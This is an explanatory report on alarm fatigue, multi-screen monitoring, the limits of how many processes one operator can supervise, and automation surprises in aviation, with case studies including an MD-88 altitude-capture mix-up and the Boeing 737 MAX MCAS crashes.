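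In three Swedish emergency departments, staff slowed down mainly for less urgent alarms when there were more alarms overall. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) found that an extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of one second in confirming the most urgent alarms and about 27 seconds for the next level down.

### Reducing nuisance alarms

Many monitor alarms end before anyone could usefully respond. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay before sounding would have silenced nearly all of those, but staff would have heard about every lasting problem 30 seconds later. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for some alarms, limits set for each patient, and software that uses all the available heart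 signals. Using more signals can reduce both false alarms and misses, which moving a limit cannot do.

The evidence that such changes improve responses is weaker than the evidence that alarms are excessive. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) tested a manual for intensive care nurses. It counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9 per cent of alarms before they had the manual and 46.9 per cent afterwards. This gain is modest, and other changes on the units between the two measurements could explain part of it. The study did not measure whether patients fared better.

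### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

The main evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records to examine 497 alerts at five American facilities. Of these alerts, 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft were no more likely to come too close together.

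Controllers watch the aircraft themselves and often acted before the alert sounded. They could treat the alert as a second opinion, which fits Manzey's finding that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. However, a comparison of five facilities might miss a small effect, and about half of these alerts were true, a much higher share than for most hospital monitors. Other air traffic warnings are less reliable. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at centres handling aircraft between airports were nuisance alerts.

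Operators elsewhere also use what they already know to judge an alarm. In *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016) observed a control room that manages the electricity supply to railway lines in London, where testing and maintenance set off spurious alarms. The operators plan much of the maintenance themselves, so they know about work that could set off an alarm. They can also confirm a failure by comparing displays, because their screens repeat the same information in several places.

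Without such clues, the decision depends on how bad a missed fault would be compared with the effort of checking. Answering an alarm that is true 4.7 per cent of the time is worthwhile if missing a fault would be more than about 21 times as bad as making a check. Glancing at a trend graph is worthwhile for almost any fault. Sending someone across the plant at night may not be, if the worst outcome is a slightly worn pump. An operator who ignores that alarm to deal with something more urgent is using the time well.

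Operators can rarely learn from experience what share of these alarms are true. Someone who gets one such alarm a week will see a true one about every five months. Even if the alarm works exactly as designed, there is a 38 per cent chance that 20 in a row will be false, and an operator who has seen only those 20 can't tell it from an alarm that is never right.

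## What happens when one person watches many screens?

People miss more events when they watch more screens, but the number of screens is a poor predictor of how many events they miss. That also depends on how much is happening on the screens, whether the person knows where to look, and how often several things need attention at once.

Watching many screens can mean three different jobs. A security guard watches sixteen camera feeds for a fight. A plant operator may have only four screens but has to find the page that matters among hundreds of pages of diagrams and graphs. A drone operator supervises several aircraft, and one may need help while the operator is busy with another. An extra screen makes the guard's job harder but can make the plant operator's easier.

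### Detecting a rare event

In a plant, the alarm system does much of the monitoring. The best evidence on how well people monitor screens without alarms comes from camera surveillance. In 1973, Tickner and Poulton tested how well people detected suspicious events on television pictures from a prison. The table shows their detection rates, as reported in *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013), beside a separate set from *Physical and Psychological Limitations*, an IAHSS Foundation paper on hospital security.

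| Pictures watched at once | Prison experiment | IAHSS figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 85% |
| 4 | 83% | 74% |
| 6 | – | 58% |
| 9 | 84% | 53% |
| 16 | 64% | – |

The two sets of figures differ widely at nine pictures. Donald's *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance* describes an experiment in which people looked for somebody carrying an open umbrella in scenes with no other umbrellas. The IAHSS figures probably come from that work, since both have a top score of 85 per cent. If so, people watching nine pictures missed nearly half of some very conspicuous targets, while people doing the prison task did much better with the same number.

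Later experiments help explain why the number of pictures predicts so little. In *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2017) showed people city photographs that flickered between two versions, one missing a single object, and timed how long they took to spot the change. Search time depended on the total amount of visual detail, whether it was in one scene or spread over several. People found an important object missing from one of nine scenes faster than a minor object missing from one of four. When they knew which scene would change, they did as well as if they were watching that scene alone.

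*Searching in CCTV* (Tatler, 2021) cites guidelines that limit one operator to 16 camera pictures, or nine if the pictures show a lot of movement. The guidelines rest partly on the prison experiment, even though people watching 16 pictures in that experiment missed more than a third of events. They also rest on how confident operators felt, but in one set of interviews only half felt comfortable with as many as four screens. A survey of 11 British control rooms found far higher workloads, between 27 and 520 cameras per operator.

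Working operators cope by choosing what to watch. Stainer and his co-authors fitted eye trackers to two police operators in Dundee, who had about 100 cameras on a wall of 47 monitors and a separate screen that could show any one of them. Each operator was recorded for three 15-minute sessions, and both spent over 90 per cent of their time looking at the single screen. The more experienced operator never looked at the wall in two of the three sessions. They chose different cameras at different times of day, watching nightclubs closely at night but seldom in the morning. The nuclear operators Roth observed also decided for themselves what was worth checking.

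This strategy is only as good as the operator's guesses. Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues warn in *See no evil* that operators can choose cameras out of habit or prejudice, so one who spends a long time watching a young man in a hooded top may miss something more serious elsewhere. The Dundee study did not measure what the two operators missed.

Donald's own experiment measured how detection changes over a long watch. Forty-two working camera operators and 31 students watched a 90-minute video, looking for four kinds of suspicious behaviour that occurred 18 times in all. Donald divided the operators into generalists and specialists by the kind of surveillance they did at work. The table gives the average number of correct detections per person in each half-hour, and the total number of false alarms.

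| Group | First half-hour | Second | Third | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Generalists | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.8 |
| Specialists | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 13.5 |

*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) reports that students and generalists detected about a third fewer targets after the first half-hour and did not significantly recover. This fits the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge relied on. Specialists, however, held steady for an hour and then improved. The specialists did better mainly on the behaviours that were hard to spot.

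The generalists also watched cameras for a living, so experience with screens does not by itself prevent the decline. The specialists may have had more relevant practice, or their employers may have picked people who were good at watching. Even the specialists missed about 40 per cent of the targets. Donald also tried to keep some participants alert by inserting graphics into the video for them to respond to. Most of them spotted most of the graphics, but they did not detect more of the real targets.

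These rates apply to a plant only where the operator has no alarm, such as when a level controller hides a slow leak. They also vary widely with the target. Donald cites detection rates of 91 per cent for staged street incidents, such as the theft of a handbag, and 25 per cent for footage from diamond-processing plants.

### Finding the right page

The psychologist David Woods compared a computer display to a keyhole. Someone looking into a room through a keyhole sees one small part at a time and has to remember the rest to work out how the parts fit together. An operator with four screens and 300 pages of plant data can see just over 1 per cent of the pages at once.

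This keyhole effect is most harmful when the operator needs to compare two parts of the plant. If the flow into a vessel is on one page and the flow out is on another, each reading can look normal while the vessel fills. To notice, the operator has to suspect a problem, remember which pages hold the two readings, and keep one number in mind while opening the other page. Operators at Milford Haven, who had no overview of the process, faced this difficulty. The operator also misses any change on a closed page unless it sets off an alarm.

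Hodgetts and her colleagues point out that each time an operator switches to a new camera view, their situation awareness drops and recovers only once they have taken in the new scene. A plant operator has to make the same adjustment when switching between pages.

Old control rooms had less of this problem because every instrument had a permanent place on the wall. An operator could tell from across the room that a group of lit tiles belonged to the cooling water system, without reading the labels, and colleagues could see the same tiles. But wall panels could be badly arranged, as at Three Mile Island. Screens let designers group related readings and change the view to suit the task, but the readings lose their fixed positions unless somebody deliberately restores them.

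In Tatler's experiments, people found camera pictures faster as they learned where each one was. Participants saw one picture briefly and then searched for it in an array of 27, which kept the same arrangement for 45 searches. A search took about three and a half seconds on average. In the first experiment, with 36 students, grouping the pictures into city centre, suburban and traffic scenes also made searches faster, but only when gaps separated the pictures. In a second experiment, Tatler told people about the grouping, and the grouping then helped with or without gaps.

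Some control rooms group their cameras by geography instead, as several guides recommend. Tatler notes that earlier tests found no benefit, although those tests used fewer pictures and had people follow suspects or look for suspicious behaviour. The participants in Tatler's experiments always knew which picture they wanted, so the results apply more to finding a page than to noticing something unexpected.

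A larger display area can also help. Stainer and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Ball and North, who spread the same picture over one, four or nine displays. People could zoom and pan to see more detail but preferred to look around the picture as it was. They found small targets best with nine displays. The extra screens made the picture easier to see without adding anything to search.

Plants apply the same idea in an overview display, a large screen that permanently shows the main readings for the whole console. Tests with working operators give it some support. At Sasol, operators who kept more closely to a strategy that began with an overview understood alarm floods better. At Halden, the choice of alarm display made hardly any difference, but every crew could also use many other screens. An overview also has to leave out most readings, so its designers must decide in advance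 which relations matter.

### Supervising several processes

Seeing a problem is only the beginning if the operator then has to leave another one unattended. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can effectively control. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, show how to measure it for robots. Fan-out is higher when a robot can go longer without attention and needs less time whenever it gets some. The usual formula is:

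FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a process can run alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. If each process can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs a 20-second intervention, the operator can help six others before returning to the first. The fan-out, the number of processes one operator can manage, is therefore seven.

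With seven processes, the operator never has a spare second. Any delay means that some process gets help late. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add a waiting time, WT:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

A wait of 20 seconds reduces the fan-out from seven to four (120 ÷ 40 + 1). A process may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help.

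The formula counts both kinds of wait as extra work, which is more accurate for unnoticed problems than for queues. An operator who sits idle for 20 seconds because a problem has gone unnoticed has lost 20 seconds. But if a process waits while the operator helps another one, the formula counts the same 20 seconds twice, as work on one process and as a wait for the other. The operator could still attend to more than four processes, although problems in each would last longer. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit under realistic delays, not a forecast of what a particular person can manage.

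Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, a slightly lower ceiling than the 80 per cent used for alarms on a single console. Without any waits, four processes take up 57 per cent of the operator's time and five take up 71 per cent, so by this limit too the operator should have four.

### What the drone experiment measured

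Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, most of them serving in the military or training as officers. Each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, and the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. This occurred seven times in one half-hour session and thirteen in the other. The researchers gave each group of three people a different version of the planning software.

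Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed their problem, compared with 35 seconds when they were in a queue. Waits for unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of total waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, where the total includes the time the operator spent working on the drones. Adding the waits to the formula cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent.

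The cut was smallest with the most automated software, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Even then, people left drones waiting because they had lost track of them. Another version, meant to spread out the operators' work, highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and long queues built up late in the harder session.

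The experiment is weak evidence for any exact limit. Every participant had four drones, so the researchers could not test whether performance collapsed above the number the formula predicts. They also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so someone who had seen a problem and was still thinking about it would have looked the same as someone who had missed it. In other simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person controlled from one to twelve aircraft, depending largely on how much the aircraft could do alone.

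### When everything needs help at once

The fan-out formula assumes that the processes are identical and independent. In the example with seven processes, each needs help one-seventh of the time. If those times were independent, all seven would need help at once in about one of every 820,000 checks. But if all seven share a power supply, a single voltage dip can disturb them together.

When seven processes need help at the same time, the operator helps them one after another. The first gets help immediately, the seventh waits two minutes, and the average wait is one minute. If a process can safely wait only 30 seconds, five of the seven get help too late. Such events are rare, so they would barely change the long-run averages in the formula.

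Something like this happened with Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person at a remote centre that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

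Cruise, a rival company that has since closed its taxi service, said in 2023 that people remotely assisted its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. An assistant with 20 cars would be busy 40 to 80 per cent of the time. The fan-out formula without waits would allow 25 to 50 cars per assistant, so Cruise had ample spare capacity on an ordinary day, but no sensible reserve would be enough if the whole fleet needed help at once.

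Remote airport towers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, have used cameras to run the tower at Örnsköldsvik airport since 2015. The work changes when one controller serves two or three quiet airports at once; working from another town does not in itself add to the workload. A controller can often spread out the work by asking one aircraft to wait, whereas a plant operator cannot delay a pump's overheating. But an emergency at one airport can take up all of the controller's attention, and fog can settle on neighbouring airports at the same time.

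Developers of small nuclear reactors want one crew to run several units. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a plan by the developer NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to twelve reactors from one control room. The plan relies on reactors that shut down and cool themselves without an operator's help, which makes the neglect time very long. Nobody has yet run such a plant, so the evidence about the crew comes from simulators. A crew that rarely needs to act gets little practice. It must also keep track of which of twelve similar units it is looking at.

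### Checking whether a control room has enough staff

Regulators need a way to judge staffing that does not depend on average workload. Around 2000, HSE inspectors noticed that chemical companies were cutting their operating teams, and HSE commissioned a method for testing whether the remaining staff could handle an emergency. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes the method, which starts from specific hazardous incidents, chosen to include those with the worst consequences and those that create the most work for the operator. For an operator with several units, the incident that creates the most work will often be a fault that affects every unit.

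For each incident, a team works through eight sets of yes-or-no questions about whether staff could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time. One set covers whether the control room operator ever goes out into the plant. If the operator may be away for 15 minutes and a loss of cooling could become unrecoverable in 10, the arrangement fails unless alarms reliably reach the operator some other way, such as by pager. The team must also show there is a reliable backup or justify doing without one.

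Other questions cover distractions such as phone calls and nuisance alarms, and whether assigned helpers can arrive in time. During an emergency, someone other than the operator should be free to call the fire brigade.

The method also grades the organisation on twelve scales, which include training, fatigue, teamwork and willingness to start an emergency shutdown. Each scale has a line between acceptable and unacceptable grades. On the training scale, a plant gets the lowest grade if new operators learn informally from colleagues. Higher grades require formal refresher training for major hazards, and then regular practice on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise.

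Brabazon and Conlin designed the method to flag a team that is too small, not to calculate the right number of people. A plant that fails can hire somebody, fix the pager, reduce nuisance alarms or give the phone to someone else. They recommend that a company assess any staffing change before making it, revise the plan until it scores at least as well as the old arrangement, and check again within six months.

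The method's developers tried it at industrial sites and judged it practical and hard to manipulate, though this is their own assessment. The results depend on which incidents the team chooses. A team that considers faults in only one unit at a time could approve a single operator for four units without asking what would happen if all four lost power together.

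## Why does automation surprise the people who supervise it?

Automation is most likely to surprise operators when it acts without a new command, its displays show little of what it is doing, and the operators don't fully understand how it works. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings proposed this explanation in a 1997 handbook chapter, drawing largely on studies of airline pilots.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how a surprise develops. It starts when the flight crew's idea of what the automation will do no longer matches its actual settings. Crews seldom notice the mismatch from the displays, and usually find out when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

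### Four causes

One cause is a wrong mental model of how the machine behaves. Modern autopilots have so many modes that it is easy to misunderstand them. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways of changing altitude on one airliner. Training managers told them that they taught pilots a set of basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job. After a simulator session, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots who stick to a few familiar methods may never find out where their understanding is wrong.

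Another cause is a mode change that nobody notices. Early automation changed mode only when somebody pressed a button. Later aircraft systems also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to prevent it from flying too slowly. Many plant controllers similarly switch from automatic to manual when their sensor signal fails. Because the operator didn't initiate the change, they have no particular reason to look at the mode display at that moment.

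Weak feedback makes such changes harder to notice. A cockpit may show a new mode with a few small letters, or only by removing some, and spread the information over several displays. Designers have also reduced older cues, such as moving throttle levers and changes in engine noise.

Finally, one input can have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots use the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle. The display shows 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees in almost the same way. At 145 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 640 feet a minute, so a pilot who mistook the mode could descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

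Several of these causes contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Selecting a lower altitude that close to the target also put the autopilot into open descent, a mode that idles the engines and ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise he was within 200 feet of the target and so did not expect a mode change. The crew discovered the mistake ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

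### Working through one surprise

In 1995, Everett Palmer of NASA described a less serious case in which every step is clear. It happened during a study of 22 airline crews who flew realistic two-hour trips in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) later analysed it mathematically in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The crew were flying level at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet as the target, which armed altitude capture, a function that should make the autopilot level the aircraft off at the target. He then set a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he pressed a button to climb at a constant airspeed instead, and capture stayed armed.

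Three seconds later, as the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot changed mode by itself to begin levelling off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to raise the climb rate to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet without slowing its climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said. He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the automatic throttle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a warning sounded.

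Capture had in fact armed correctly. The captain had cancelled it by turning the wheel.

Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, explain this by drawing the autopilot as a state machine, a description that lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Leaving out details that don't matter here, the autopilot has four states:

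- climbing with capture off
- climbing with capture armed
- levelling off, with capture no longer armed
- holding altitude

A pilot could reasonably use a simpler model with three states: climbing without a limit, climbing to a limit, and holding altitude. In this model, the climb settings control how the aircraft climbs, and capture controls where it stops. Once the pilot arms capture, it stays on until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot turns it off.

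The table follows both versions through the events that matter, starting from a climb with capture off.

| Event | Autopilot's actual state | State in the pilot's model | Do both predict levelling off at 5,000 feet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms capture | Climbing, capture armed | Climbing to a limit | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off, capture no longer armed | Climbing to a limit | Yes |
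| Pilot changes the climb rate | Climbing, capture off | Climbing to a limit | No, only the pilot's model does |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Still climbing | Holding altitude | – |

The pilot's model is incomplete at the second event because it has no separate state for levelling off. This does no harm at first, because the aircraft is still set to stop at 5,000 feet, as the pilot expects. That expectation becomes wrong once the pilot changes the climb rate. A moment earlier, the same turn of the wheel would have changed the climb rate and left capture armed.

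The display's only warning was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from the window showing what was armed, while another window showed the new mode. Nobody could have read that in a tenth of a second, so closer attention would not have prevented the captain's action, though it might have helped him catch the error in the roughly 15 seconds he had before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

Rushby used a technique called model checking to search for such mismatches automatically. He described the autopilot and the pilot's model to a computer program, along with a rule that should always hold:

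capture is on in the pilot's model = the autopilot has capture armed, or is already levelling off

The program then tried every possible order of events. It found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

Fixing the design was harder than finding the fault. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had proposed an obvious repair, which was to keep capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby used the program to test his version of this change and found a new surprise. If the pilot pressed the altitude hold button during the climb, the autopilot now cancelled capture, but in the pilot's mental model it was still armed.

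Rushby removed that problem, and the program found another. A second press of the capture button was supposed to cancel capture, but if the pilot pressed it after the aircraft had begun to level off, the aircraft continued to do so. He finally made the button do nothing during that stage, and the program found no further mismatch. But the pilot in his model also expects the press to do nothing then, so the repair works only if real pilots know this.

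He also modelled a forgetful pilot, who sometimes misremembers whether capture is on. A light showing whether capture was armed prevented every surprise that followed from a pilot's action, provided the pilot checked it before acting.

Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and he chose a plausible mental model instead of taking one from pilots. The method can therefore show that a design could surprise a sensible person, but not how often it will.

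### How much pilots know, and where they look

Sarter and Woods tested pilots' understanding directly by having 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour trip in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen already flew the type, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control, and the pilots answered questions at various points during the trip.

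Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but most of the pilots had trouble in less common situations.

| Task | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots, disconnecting the automatic throttle without a prompt | 4 |
| Predict both of the main mode indications during the take-off run | 5 |
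| Recall the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways of leaving the approach mode | 3 |

The abandoned take-off was potentially the most dangerous case. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots described pulling back the levers and braking but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. Three of them remembered it when asked. One of the four who got it right thought he was just following standard procedure and did not know what would have happened if he had left it connected.

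The researchers also switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The simulator showed the failure by removing some symbols from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time these delays precisely, but they concluded that removing something is a poor way to signal a fault.

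Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would fly to it, nine times in total. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each. But the two groups differed markedly on only three tasks in the scenario, so regular flying had not filled most of the gaps.

Sarter and Woods designed the trip to expose weak points, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary flights. Some of the results come from pilots' answers to questions, not from what they did under pressure. The sample was also small and came from a single airline.

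A larger study suggests that how well pilots understand automation depends heavily on the feature involved. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19 to 86 per cent across the events.

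Automation can surprise even pilots who know its modes if they don't notice which one is active. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight with several difficult automation events. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode displays. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and they missed changes the automation made by itself.

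Pilots sometimes looked at the name of the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the flight. Mumaw and Billman cite this research in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* as evidence that looking at an indication may not be enough to understand it. They add that people can also be aware of information they have not looked at, so eye tracking alone cannot measure what an operator knows.

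Most of this evidence comes from cockpits, where a surprise can become dangerous within seconds. A plant operator often has longer to notice that a controller has switched to manual, but a console may have hundreds of controllers, and nobody can keep checking the mode of each one.

### How often surprises happen

Automation surprises are fairly common in airline flying, but few cause harm. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. The typical pilot surveyed flew 28 flights a month, which works out to about one surprise every 110 flights.

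Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. Only one of the events pilots described led to damage. De Boer and Hurts estimate that once every one to three years, a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, with more complex flight modes, and in duty periods longer than eight hours.

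The pilots volunteered and answered from memory, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Pilots who remembered a surprise may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate the estimate. But the survey could not count mode changes that nobody noticed, and these were common in the eye-tracking study.

Woods and Sarter think that crews' expertise is one reason so few surprises lead to accidents. Pilots develop their own habits for dealing with awkward automation, and warn one another about features that can surprise them. Accidents tend to happen when something else is wrong too, such as fatigue, poor communication or an unusual situation. A series of small misunderstandings then turns a problem that looks minor into what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident.

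### Do "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

In accident reports, investigators often write that a crew was complacent or lost situation awareness. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in a 2004 paper that such terms can rename a failure without explaining it. If an investigator says that a pilot missed a mode change because of lost situation awareness, and the only evidence for the lost awareness is the missed change, the explanation is circular and gives a designer nothing to fix. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a related tendency to stop looking for the cause of a failure after reaching the people closest to it.

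Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness and complacency separately from the failure they are meant to explain. To measure situation awareness, they can stop a simulator and question the operators, as the Halden researchers did. To measure complacency, they can compare how often someone checks an instrument with how often a careful person would need to. Situation awareness differs from performance because an operator may be well aware of a problem and still handle it badly, or be unaware of it and still avoid a bad outcome.

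Sarter and Woods were closer to the critics, even though they studied mode awareness themselves. They called situation awareness "just a label" for several mental processes, such as directing attention and thinking ahead. They also doubted the method of stopping the simulator to question pilots, because a pilot who is asked about a particular reading can infer that it matters, and may then recall more than they would have thought of unprompted.

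*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses the Dutch survey to compare two rival theories. In Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's theory, reliable automation gradually makes people trust it too much and check it too little, until a failure sharply reduces their trust. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's theory, people interpret what they see through their current understanding, and revise that understanding when the mismatch between the two becomes too large to ignore.

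Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent said it had not changed their trust in the system, and only 9 per cent reported a large loss of trust. In 89 per cent of cases, the pilots had discovered the problem themselves. De Boer and Dekker conclude that both results favour the second theory, since under the first theory an overtrusting pilot would usually need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem.

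This is weak evidence against complacency. A pilot who has flown hundreds of trouble-free hours could reasonably keep trusting the system after one odd event, and pilots may prefer to remember that they caught a problem themselves. Dekker was also a party to the dispute.

The answers about causes are even harder to interpret. Pilots could name several causes for each surprise, and they cited a system malfunction in 63 per cent of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker take most of these to be misunderstandings by the pilot, because real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft, but they acknowledge that confirming this would require studying individual events. They also report that too much trust accounted for only 12 per cent of answers, or 38 of the 315 causes named. However, there were only 180 surprises, so pilots cited too much trust in 21 per cent of them.

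*Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) presents the two approaches as fundamentally different, but they may be compatible in practice. Measuring whether operators check too rarely can help predict who will miss a mode change, but it doesn't explain why the display made the change so easy to miss. In Palmer's case, calling the captain complacent would have added nothing to the explanation, because the sequence of modes already explains why a sensible action had the wrong effect.

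### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, pilots faced an automation surprise and several alerts at once. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines what Boeing had assumed about pilots. It relies on preliminary accident reports.

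The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up with a switch and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

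On the Lion Air flight, the faulty left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, a dangerous loss of lift. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit also disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and five seconds later MCAS began pushing the nose down again.

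The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, and retracted them again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered these pushes but did not fully counter the last few.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several pushes, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. The captain turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, but only the last dealt with the movement pushing the nose down.

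After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off, but knowing this procedure was not enough to save the Ethiopian flight. The flight data suggest that the crew did turn off the motor. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two short electric trim inputs, which means the motor was probably on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

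The crews received too few alerts to count as an alarm flood in a control room. They had a shaking column, speed and altitude readings that disagreed and, on the Ethiopian flight, a general caution light. The faulty sensor caused every one of these alerts, but none indicated this or showed that the stabiliser was the most urgent problem. Woods and Sarter had observed two decades earlier that automation tends to require the most from its users when they are already busy with another problem.

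Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS operated by mistake. It made the stabiliser move, and pilots felt the heavier controls and saw the nose drop. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the column did not shake and the instruments did not disagree. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, trim against it immediately and, if it continued, follow the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. On this basis, it classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

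These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. One likely reason is that Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but the actual movement stopped and started. The NTSB stressed that it did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, and other manufacturers to reassess their airliners, wherever a safety case relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly. It wanted the reassessments to include every alert the underlying fault could cause, and to lead to changes in design, procedures or training where needed. It also wanted the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem.

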